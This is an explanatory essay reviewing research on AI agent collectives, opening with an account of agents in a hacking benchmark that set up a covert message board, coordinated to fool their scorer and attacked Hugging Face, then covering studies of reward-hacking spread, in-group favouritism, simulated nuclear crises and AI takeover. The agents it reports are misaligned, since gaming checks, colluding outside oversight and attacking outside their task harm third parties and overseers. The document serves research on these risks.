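In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can break into software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. Many had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way, and on 8 July one of these agents started a message board with a request for help. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

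METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, reconstructed what happened from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They found that the agents soon knew the answers they needed but believed an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. The board's main project was to fool this scorer, and the agents attacked Hugging Face largely to find clues about it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed without any of this work.

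One agent with a large computing budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and began handing out work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Agents that accepted these assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents.

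The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. They used "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a plan. When the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding, a teammate looked up what others had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file. The agent responsible for the file later thanked it. The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody answered. Others overwrote their peers' work or ignored requests to pause.

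After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. By 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages between them. A later group of agents found the board and also began signing. Within days of meeting, the agents had created a way to show who wrote a message, though at least one seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

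**How agents persuaded each other.** Some experiments could end an agent's run or ruin its chance of passing, while the results would help only the others. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little computing budget left. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay for two hours. It seems to have gone ahead after another agent told it that it had no score left to lose and that the result would "save hundreds". An agent with a very large budget also hesitated until others urged it to sacrifice itself.

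This resembles the self-sacrifice that Shulman expected of superorganisms, but the volunteers often had little to lose. Many believed that the scorer would fail them anyway because they had already seen the answer by forbidden means. The agent that first proposed one of the risky experiments abandoned its own attempt after deciding that the risk to its task was too great. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, so they were not all copies of one model, but they still worked together. Both models came from OpenAI, so their cooperation is little evidence of whether rival companies' models would do the same.

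Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it thought an action was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission.

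Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. One asked the board whether it could email the owner of a dataset to request access. Another vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The veto apparently came from the agent that had found the login details used in the attack, so it objected to one tactic while helping with a more serious one. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

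The investigators took 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and used AI to classify their stated reasons for joining. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining credentials or equipment for general use | 66 |
| Exploring to see what turned up | 44 |
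| Carrying out an assignment | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

METR and Redwood Research concluded that most agents wanted information about the scorer and were also generally inclined to help their peers. Agents gave away discoveries that brought them no benefit, and they did not seem to leave the work to others. However, most of them wanted the same kind of thing for themselves, which is different from wanting the group to succeed. A method of fooling the scorer would help every agent that had it, so an agent lost little by sharing one. The agents might have behaved differently if only one of them could pass.

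The investigators said they had not checked the table in detail. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the transcripts, and suspected it might have made the agents look more coordinated than they were.

Shared training also helps to explain the incident. The research model's training covered persistence and "multiagent collaboration", according to a passage of OpenAI's report that the news site CyberScoop quotes. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that models sometimes improvised ways to communicate during training, and that training then reinforced this. OpenAI thinks the behaviour grew out of exercises in which working with other agents was allowed and useful. The agents also faced the same difficulty, since no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed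 on the board.

The agents could have started working together because of their training and a common problem, before any of them cared about a group. OpenAI reports that some agents later stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued whatever might help the group. But nobody ran the same agents without a message board for comparison, so it is unclear how much the group changed its members. The agents also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. In a later test, the model was over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

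### Copying a teammate's cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, with the design and predictions registered in advance. The agents had to write programs that passed a set of tests, but one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. An agent could submit a correct program anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

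Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna model. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent of them cheated. In teams whose members could read each other's earlier submissions, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when there was nothing yet to read, 33 per cent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions rather than to working in a group. The sentence told agents that the system accepted any program that passed the visible tests. When lone agents were given the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who were not given it.

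An accepted cheat might spread because it gives agents permission or because it shows them a method. Vaid found evidence for both. When agents were also told that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalised, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent, but most agents still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats still went on to cheat.

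Loyalty to the teammate seems to have mattered much less. When the cheater recommended its approach in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when it said nothing. Agents did copy a cheat slightly more often when the record presented it as a teammate's work (all 84 did) than as their own earlier attempt (72 did).

When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of them cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen no cheat. The difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Replacing agents regularly, as Shulman suggested for other reasons, might therefore limit the spread of cheating, as long as the new agents cannot read the old submissions.

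### How far a cheat travels

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether one agent's cheating could spread through a large organisation. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without a label showing whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest.

On the first problem, 11 per cent of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30 per cent did three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Seeing honest teammates fail may also have caused some of the cheating. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest programs fail, and none did when the record was empty.

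The spread also depended heavily on the task. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, even though the networks again contained a planted cheater.

Not every model copies cheats. When models could see one accepted cheat instead of none, the cheating rate rose from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Training may explain the difference, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. All the tasks involved programming, so it is unknown whether agents would copy an attack on a rival as readily.

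### Helpful norms

Two years earlier, researchers had hoped that groups of agents would restrain their members. In *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation*, Lai, Potter and colleagues (2024) proposed letting agents form societies without assigned roles or goals. They put ten agents based on Claude 2.1 into a simulated cocktail party, where the agents chose whom to talk to over 30 rounds. Over time, the agents talked more to familiar partners and less to strangers.

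Some of them then played a game in pairs. Each player received $100 and decided how much to put into a common pot, which grew by 30 per cent before the players split it equally. A player therefore got back only 65 cents of each dollar it contributed, but if both gave everything, each ended up with $130. Agents that had not attended the party gave $72.50 on average, while two pairs that had attended gave $87.80 and $97.

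Lai and colleagues also tested how the agents reacted to a player that gave nothing. In their next game, agents without a group cut their contributions by $38.50, while agents from the party cut theirs by $20.25 in one trio and $13.25 in another. Without a group, the next agent in the chain also cut its contribution, from $80 to $27, after meeting the agent that had been cheated, but in the party groups the next agent did not give less.

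This is weak evidence that groups protect themselves. Both trios came from a single party where the conversations were relentlessly positive, so the agents may have cooperated because they had just read a lot of friendly text. Lai and colleagues warned that a group might fail to develop protective norms, or that harmful agents might become central to it, which is closer to what happened in the July incident.

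Vaid's experiments give better evidence that honest members can help. When one of six teammates had cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one honest agent posted a warning in the chat, and to 2 after two warnings. In the large networks, warnings held cheating at 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without them. But warnings were less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. In that case, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label.

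Agents find it harder to resist a liar when nobody warns them. Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could detect the lies only by noticing contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent.

Agents can also create conventions that nobody gave them. In the naming game, agents repeatedly meet in pairs and succeed if both choose the same name for something. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that groups of language models that settled on one name did so 2 to 28 times faster than a standard mathematical model of the process. A minority can also overturn a convention. In one run, 6 agents that never changed their choice converted the other 18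 after 162 interactions. Such a minority could replace either a harmful norm or a helpful one.

Critics have suggested that such agents merely repeat conventions from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that a group following a memorised script would not switch conventions when a few members insisted on a different one. But it also describes groups based on the model Llama 3.1 that switched without a minority pushing for it, because the model had a strong bias towards the second convention. Interaction can therefore create a norm, but the agents' shared training influences whether it lasts.

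Some groups of agents also enforce their norms. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes agents that developed metanorms through conversation alone. A metanorm is a rule about enforcing other rules, such as a rule to punish anyone who fails to punish a rule-breaker. Metanorms could help a collective police itself, but they could just as well enforce a harmful rule.

*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) points out that good behaviour inside a group can have several causes, because different social processes can produce similar results. Agents may keep a rule because others would punish them for breaking it, because everyone around them keeps it, or because their training taught them to. These agents may behave alike in a stable group, but they could differ in how they treat an outsider who cannot punish anyone and has never heard of the rule.

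## How today's AI agents treat rivals

An agent that follows the rules within its own group might still exploit outsiders. Researchers have begun to test this with games in which one language model can gain at another's expense. The results differ greatly between models, and changing the instructions can sometimes reverse them.

### Repeated games and bargaining

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The main prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the electricity game and lasted ten rounds, a length disclosed to the models. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so 71.5 per cent. People who play a single round cooperate about 37 per cent of the time.

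GPT-5 Nano played against other models as well as fixed programs such as tit for tat, while Opus 4.6 played only against fixed programs. But the two models also responded very differently to cooperation. After an opponent cooperated, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2 per cent. After an opponent defected, both almost always defected.

The models differed even more in the last round, when nobody could retaliate. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten, while Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten. A collective that is about to gain a decisive advantage over its rival is in a similar position to a player in the last round, so a long record of cooperation like Gemini's would give the rival little assurance that the collective would keep cooperating.

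A model's successor may also behave quite differently. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. A year earlier, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this greatly reduced their scores.

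In an earlier study, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes tested whether cooperation would grow over generations of agents. The agents decided how much to give each other, and the more successful half survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those based on GPT-4o, and did not rise reliably among those based on Gemini 1.5. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that the newcomers' strategies might have drifted in these directions without any selection. Each population also used a single model, so agents based on different models never interacted.

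The language of the prompt can influence an agent's behaviour more than the choice of model does. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that every model it tested was most likely to defect unconditionally when the prompt was in Arabic. Prompts in English and Chinese more often led to strategies that adapted to results.

The models differed less in bargaining. Affonso found that they demanded between 32 and 51 per cent of the prize on average, regardless of how much they cooperated in other games. Two sides that each demand less than half can always agree, so these models would rarely make the incompatible demands that cause a commitment race. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested models bargaining over supply contracts when each side knew things the other did not. More capable models captured more of the possible gains and were better at avoiding contracts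 that would leave them worse off. This is mildly encouraging, since private information is one of the main causes of war that Fearon identifies, but neither side in these negotiations could attack the other.

Researchers have paid less attention to contests over a shared resource, though one of Affonso's games was such a contest. The flood of requests in Anthropic's tests looked more like a failure to coordinate than an attempt to harm anyone.

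### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave models more room to threaten and deceive each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, truthfully or not, and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

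At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Nuclear threats and attacks made the opponent de-escalate only a quarter of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but Gemini chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and the simulation made it more severe. The simulation did this at random to represent accidents, and only the side that had the accident was told it was one.

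GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its typical peak of escalation rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 450 meant using nuclear weapons on the battlefield and 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. It used nuclear weapons in both resource crises that had a deadline, and won both. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

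The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that escalated further gained territory at the other's expense, and a large enough lead ended the game. Some instructions told the aggressor that the opportunity might not come again. The models had little to gain from a compromise and no way to make one binding. Their refusal to concede anything is still worrying, but the share of these games that turned nuclear is a poor guide to how often AIs would fight when they could share the electricity or build another power station.

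The models showed no general solidarity with their own copies. Two copies of Claude reached the nuclear options by turn 4, and one had won by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing, but GPT-5.2 was usually restrained against any opponent when it had no deadline. When it played Claude in the same scenario, Claude escalated the game to nuclear use. The instructions described each opponent as a hostile foreign leader, so the models might have acted differently if they had known they were facing a copy.

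### Whether agents favour their own kind

The most direct test of the borg-versus-borg outcome would set up two groups, each made of copies of a different model, and give them something scarce to share or fight over. It would then compare how agents treated their copies and their rivals, both when labels showed which group each agent belonged to and when those labels were hidden. Few experiments come close to this, and the main ones each cover only part of it.

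*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, with and without telling them how similar their opponent was to them. Without this information, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine always defected when the reported similarity was 0 per cent and always cooperated when it was 100 per cent. These six switched to cooperating somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent.

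This pattern would produce united collectives with no trust between them. It also fits the argument that similar players will choose alike, so it need not involve loyalty. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities. Others cooperated after learning only that a similarity score existed, without being told the score. It is unclear what score the models of two rival companies would receive.

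In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested whether labels alone could divide agents based on the same model. Chen put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent split ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then gave the agents one-off decisions in which they could also keep points for themselves.

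Among models that showed a bias from the label alone, the bias was typically about 6 points when agents gave up nothing by giving, and about 2 when they could keep the points. In 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, the ten rounds of play then added roughly 3.5 to 8 points, and the bias extended to strangers with the same label.

To find out why, Chen replaced the real history of play with invented histories. The table shows how many more points, out of ten, agents gave to their own group than to the other. The first two columns of figures show the separate effects of the label and of real play.

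| Model | Label alone | Added by ten real rounds | Invented history: each group favours itself | Invented history: own group favours the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.3 | 7.8 | 9.0 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.6 | −6.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.2 | −5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.7 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −3.2 |

Most agents copied what they had seen their group do, even when their group had favoured the other group. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 looked impartial in real play because they began by sharing equally and then saw everyone else do the same. The exception was Opus 5.5, which copied generosity to the other group but mostly did not copy favouritism towards its own.

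The agents also took individuals' past behavior into account. The 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to an outsider who had been generous than to a member of their own group who had been mean to them. Rewriting the instructions in plain prose removed the effect of past play on GPT-4.1 Mini, but the nine stronger models showed the effect with every wording.

Being attacked did not reliably unite a group. In one version of Chen's experiment, another group excluded, blamed and robbed an agent's group for five rounds, after which favouritism rose in some models and fell in others. When agents could give up 3 of their 10 points to leave their group, every agent based on GPT-6 Astra left, whereas members of Shulman's superorganisms would have stayed. Most of the agents that left joined a neutral third group. The only way Chen's agents could act against outsiders was to give them fewer points,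 so the experiment measured favouritism, not willingness to attack.

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families. The agents had to reach a common decision, such as electing a leader, and gained nothing by favouring their own family. When labels showed which family each agent belonged to, the agents split into factions that followed the labels, and the success rate across the cooperative tasks fell from 96 to 81 per cent. Factions appeared in all 24 set-ups with visible labels and in none of the 12 without them.

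The agents formed factions by label even when the researchers had shuffled the labels, so that a Qwen model might be called Gemma. Colours had a similar effect. The agents were therefore sorting themselves by what they had been told rather than by recognising how their own model family thinks or writes. An operator who runs all the agents can easily fix this by hiding the labels, but rival collectives will need some way to identify their members.

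Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, put agents into two competing teams of three, all based on the same small model. Microsoft's Phi-4 cooperated 21 per cent of the time in repeated games without teams, 13 per cent when it played only against the other team, and 43 per cent when it played against both teammates and opponents. All three models tested cooperated more within teams than between them, though the gap was small for one.

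Much of this follows from the agents' instructions, which were to seek a high score for their team as well as themselves. If a teammate cooperates, the team earns 6 points when the agent cooperates and 5 when it defects. If the teammate defects, the team earns 5 points when the agent cooperates and 2 when it defects. Cooperating with a teammate therefore always helps the team, but an agent facing an outsider always earns more by defecting. A company that rewarded its agents only for the company's success would create the same incentives.

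Developers may also be able to change a model's hostility directly. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) identified a pattern of activity inside a model that accompanied hostile replies to members of another group. Strengthening the pattern made the model more hostile, and weakening it made the model less so. A company could use this method to calm its agents, and a military could use it to make agents more hostile.

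### An AI trained as if it were alone

All these models were first trained mostly without rivals. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative*, by the independent researcher Rakshit Trivedi and four co-authors affiliated with Google DeepMind, argues that this is a basic flaw that more intelligence will not fix.

Developers usually train an AI on data that does not react to it. The probability that situation *s*′ follows when the AI takes action *a* in situation *s* is therefore fixed, and is written *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). After release, people, institutions and other AIs respond to how the AI behaves, so the probability also depends on the AI's policy, π, and becomes *P*π(*s*′ | *s*, *a*).

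Suppose collective A learns from old records that B leaves 20 units of electricity unused every night, and starts taking them. B responds by storing the units or reserving them in advance. A's conclusion was correct until A acted on it, which Trivedi and colleagues call self-undermining. They expect the problem to grow as AIs become more capable, because an AI that exploits a pattern more thoroughly gives others more reason to change it.

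When agents adapt to one another, they can often settle into any of several stable outcomes, or equilibria. Two agents might end up sharing reliably or hoarding permanently. Trivedi and colleagues define cooperation as the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones. In their view, an AI has to take part in this process with others and cannot replace it by solving a harder task alone.

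Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a superintelligence could predict how others would respond, because no past data describe a world containing that AI, others may react to the prediction itself, and there are too many possible combinations of responses to model. They add that people may reject even a correct decision if they had no part in making it. The point about missing data is weaker if one AI can read another's code, since it could then simulate the other's response before acting.

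Another objection is that competition will weed out uncooperative AIs. Trivedi and colleagues reply that this works only under certain conditions, such as repeated dealings with identifiable partners, and that Tonini and Galke built these conditions into their experiment. The extra cooperation in that experiment was also mainly within teams, so the result gives little reason to expect competition to bring peace between teams.

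The experiments support parts of the argument. GPT-6 Astra settled into equal sharing or strong favouritism depending on the behaviour it had seen, which a test without history would have missed. In Payne's games, Gemini twice predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back because it had done so before, and GPT-5.2 then launched a nuclear attack. Affonso's 25 models were about equally good at games of coordination and competition but differed enormously in cooperation, so skill at coordinating and competing does not seem to make a model cooperative.

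These results do not show that training of this kind usually produces uncooperative AIs. Google's models became far more cooperative over a few generations, and Anthropic's most capable models cooperated more than its cheaper ones. Trivedi and colleagues could fairly reply that a prisoner's dilemma with known rules is just another fixed task, but that would leave their prediction about superintelligence largely untested.

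They recommend testing AIs against opponents that adapt. Affonso's most advanced models faced only fixed programs, and many of Chen's agents read invented histories. Even when live models played each other, they could not change the rules. Future collectives might inspect each other's code, merge, or build more of what they both need, and in a war they could lose everything rather than a few points. Games can show how a particular model tends to behave and what makes it more hostile, which would help a company decide whether to let it negotiate. Researchers cannot yet use games to estimate the odds of war between collectives, especially when behaviour changes so much from one model to the next.

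More training with other agents might improve cooperation among a company's own agents without doing much for cooperation with rivals' agents. A company can easily train thousands of its own agents together, and OpenAI had trained the main model in the July 2026 incident to collaborate. But a company may have no access to its rivals' newest models until they are released, so its agents would have had very little practice at cooperating with agents from outside the company.

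## Whether peace among machines would protect humans

Even if the collectives overcome these problems and live at peace, humans could still lose, because two collectives that agree on how to split the electricity might not leave any for people. Most proposals for an AI society in which humans might be safe start from something AIs would want for their own reasons, such as secure property or trade, and try to include humans in it.

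### Living under one law

Robin Hanson's *Prefer Law To Values* argues that, in a future with robots, good law matters more to people than the robots' values. People who have to move abroad look for a country where they can prosper and where the law protects them from theft and violence. They care much less about how its inhabitants answer survey questions about values. Hanson thought two groups had missed this point. When he asked his students in 2009 what kind of robots they would want in the future, most wanted weak, short-lived robots that people could easily kill. At a workshop around the same time, most of the experts thought it very important that robots have the right values.

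Hanson thought humans should judge robots in the same way. While robots are about as capable as people, the best robots are skilled partners who obey the law. Once robots are far more capable, humans will have few skills to sell and will live on what they own, like retirees choosing a country. Humans could live well if robots kept the peace with them under the same law that robots used among themselves. Even a small share of the wealth might be enough. If the economy grew a thousandfold and humans kept 1 per cent of it, they would have ten times what the whole economy produces today.

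Secure property would not protect everyone from high prices. *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson's follow-up, grants that richer neighbours might outbid your descendants for scarce things such as sea views. Neighbours with different tastes help here, since people who prefer mountains leave the sea views to others. Different tastes would help less with electricity, which AIs and humans both need. The law would stop a collective from stealing a family's electricity but not from outbidding the family for it. People who owned nothing might then be unable to live, though owners of power stations would gain from the higher price.

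AIs would also need a reason to obey the law. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a LessWrong post, describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with anyone whom a stronger party tries to dominate. Someone who wants to rob a minority has to persuade most of the powerful to break that promise at the same moment, and anyone they approach may report them. Once a majority has robbed one minority, everyone also has more reason to expect another robbery, and some of the robbers may be its victims. Both obstacles could restrain AIs that care nothing for humans, because neither depends on kindness.

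A simple calculation shows how much of this fear would be enough to protect humans. Suppose ten equally strong collectives own 90 per cent of all property and humans own the rest. If the collectives seize the human share and split it equally, each one's share rises from 9 to 10 per cent. But if the seizure also creates a probability *p* that a given collective will later lose everything in the same way, its expected share is 10 × (1 − *p*) per cent, which is less than 9 per cent if *p* is above 10 per cent. In general, the seizure raises each collective's expected share only if *p* is smaller than the humans' share of all property. If humans owned just 1 per cent, a risk slightly above 1 per cent would protect them, because the collectives would have so little to gain.

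The LessWrong post warns that this protection disappears if the collectives think robbing humans would set no precedent. If there is an obvious line between humans and AIs, an AI that proposes robbing humans can expect other AIs to take its side, so it risks little. The AIs might also see robbing humans as a special case, because there would be no equally obvious line for choosing the next victims. The post therefore recommends that humans and AIs live under the same laws, and suggests that humans would be safer among many kinds of robots and human-machine mixtures.

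Three agents with as much power as everyone else combined could plot a takeover far more easily than millions could. Hanson's plan is therefore poorly suited to a world with two or three united collectives, even if they are at peace. One of Hanson's readers similarly replied that any such law must include effective ways to prevent centralised power.

### Giving AIs something to lose

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi proposes that AIs with lasting goals should be able to earn wages and own property. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs. An AI with savings would lose from a revolution that made all property insecure. The other American states could easily defeat Alaskans in a war and take about a trillion dollars of property from them. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because every other owner would then fear being next, and people would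 stop working and investing.

His main historical evidence is Soviet Russia, where the government confiscated land and factories after 1917. According to AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. A world war and a civil war also damaged the economy in those years, so confiscation cannot explain the whole collapse. The comparison is also weak because the Soviet government took property from people whose work the economy needed, whereas humans might one day produce nothing that AIs want.

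Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, objected that AIs could agree to rob only those who do no useful work, and every working AI would feel safe. Assadi answered that no AI can count on being useful forever. If weak, medium and strong AIs all have jobs now, the weak ones will expect better AIs to replace them eventually, leaving them with only their savings. They would then be in the same position as the humans, so they have a reason to oppose a rule that allows robbing the useless.

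This answer assumes that progress will continue and older AIs will become obsolete. If upgrades could keep every AI useful, none would have to fear obsolescence. Assadi raised that possibility and asked why humans could not then have upgrades too. Filan replied that AIs would probably be easier to upgrade. A collective that regularly replaced its members with better ones, and cared only about the collective, would have even less reason to identify with retired humans. Assadi's argument works best for AIs that expect to grow old as individuals, and the members of Shulman's superorganisms would not live that way.

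Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a related proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They would let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, so that humans and AIs could make many small trades. Both sides would then gain more from continued trade than from war. Unlike Assadi's version, this one requires AIs to want something from humans.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI rights for human safety* doubted that humans would have anything to offer for long. In standard economics, even the less productive side usually finds work, because the more productive side has a limited number of workers and gains by using them for what they do best. But companies could create new AI workers on demand. If an extra AI could do a person's job for 10 cents an hour in computing costs, no employer would have a financial reason to pay the person more.

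### AIs that do not need law

Hanson's plan assumes that AIs will need law to deal with each other. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replied that AIs that can merge their goals won't need it, so trying to preserve human law into the AI era would probably be futile. In the calculation above, the ten collectives could rob the humans and merge at the same time. There would then be no separate collectives to rob each other, so *p* would be zero and even a tiny human share would be worth taking.

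Assadi doubts that AIs will coordinate this well, because private information, commitment problems and the opacity of neural networks would still make it hard. Two AIs might jointly build a "treaty bot", a third AI that enforces their agreement, but either could hide a flaw in it. On AXRP, Assadi also asked what the point of merging would be. One answer, from the earlier example, is that both sides could gain more from merging than from war. The doubts about verification are stronger, but they apply more to present AIs than to AIs that can design their successors.

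If AIs coordinated far better than humans, even without merging, they might treat humans as humans treat animals, which people rarely trade with. Assadi answered that people cannot bargain with ants because ants cannot communicate, whereas AIs can talk to humans. Among humans, large differences in organisation seldom lead to robbery. Amazon coordinates hundreds of thousands of people, but it doesn't take the property of someone selling ice cream on a beach. Filan accepted this as evidence that few improvements in coordination leave the less organised party helpless. But he thought it would be a strange coincidence if humans had already made every improvement that matters as much as language did.

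The Amazon example also depends on a government stronger than Amazon. Assadi's own worst case, the British settlement of Tasmania in the nineteenth century, had no shared law. The settlers met people who had been isolated for about 12,000 years and had lost most of their technology. The settlers killed many of them in a brief war, removed the survivors to a penal colony, and took all the land. Assadi concludes that AIs are most likely to rob humans if a powerful and clearly separate AI society suddenly meets human society, and least likely if many kinds of AI gradually join organisations that include humans. In January 2026 he put the chance of a sudden, software-driven jump in AI ability at 5 to 10 per cent. Readers who think such a jump is more likely have reason to be less confident in the plan.

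A merger need not be bad for humans. If collective A wants people to do well and collective B is indifferent, the merged agent will give some weight to what A wants. Humans would then be safe because A cared about them, with or without a law. But if neither side cares about humans, and humans are too weak to threaten a war, the negotiators have no reason to give them any weight. Dai's objection therefore makes the AIs' values matter again, which Hanson had hoped to avoid.

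### Voluntary cooperation

Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson make a broader case for shared rules in *Gaming the Future*. One chapter, the Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, describes civilisation as a superintelligence that already exists, because it combines the abilities of many people and institutions to solve problems that none could solve alone. Civilisation mostly serves human interests because people increasingly deal with each other by consent, and both sides of a voluntary deal expect to gain. The chapter proposes bringing AIs into this system one by one instead of building a single AI to run the world.

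The writers think trying to build a singleton would be dangerous even if its makers meant well, because it could provoke a rival state to attack first. This could happen even if a singleton were impossible, as long as the rival believed one could be built. They take the US Constitution as a model. Its designers gave officials limited powers and set institutions against each other, accepting some inefficiency to make tyranny less likely. In the same way, each AI would have a narrow role and would depend on the rules to get what it wanted from the rest. The writers say this arrangement could fail if one participant became nearly as large as the rest of the world.

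A reader on LessWrong objected that voluntary cooperation has been great for humans but not for orangutans. Orangutans have abilities that people lack, yet they contribute almost nothing to human society, and people have taken their forests. Humans might similarly have nothing to contribute to a society of superintelligent AIs. For example, the best chess player is now a machine working alone, even though a human could in principle help it.

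The chapter partly answers this by attributing the mistreatment of animals to the lack of any rules of consent between species. It points out that humans can still set such rules for the minds they create, a chance orangutans never had. But the rules would have to last after humans became too weak to enforce them, which leaves the problem of why the strong would continue to obey the law.

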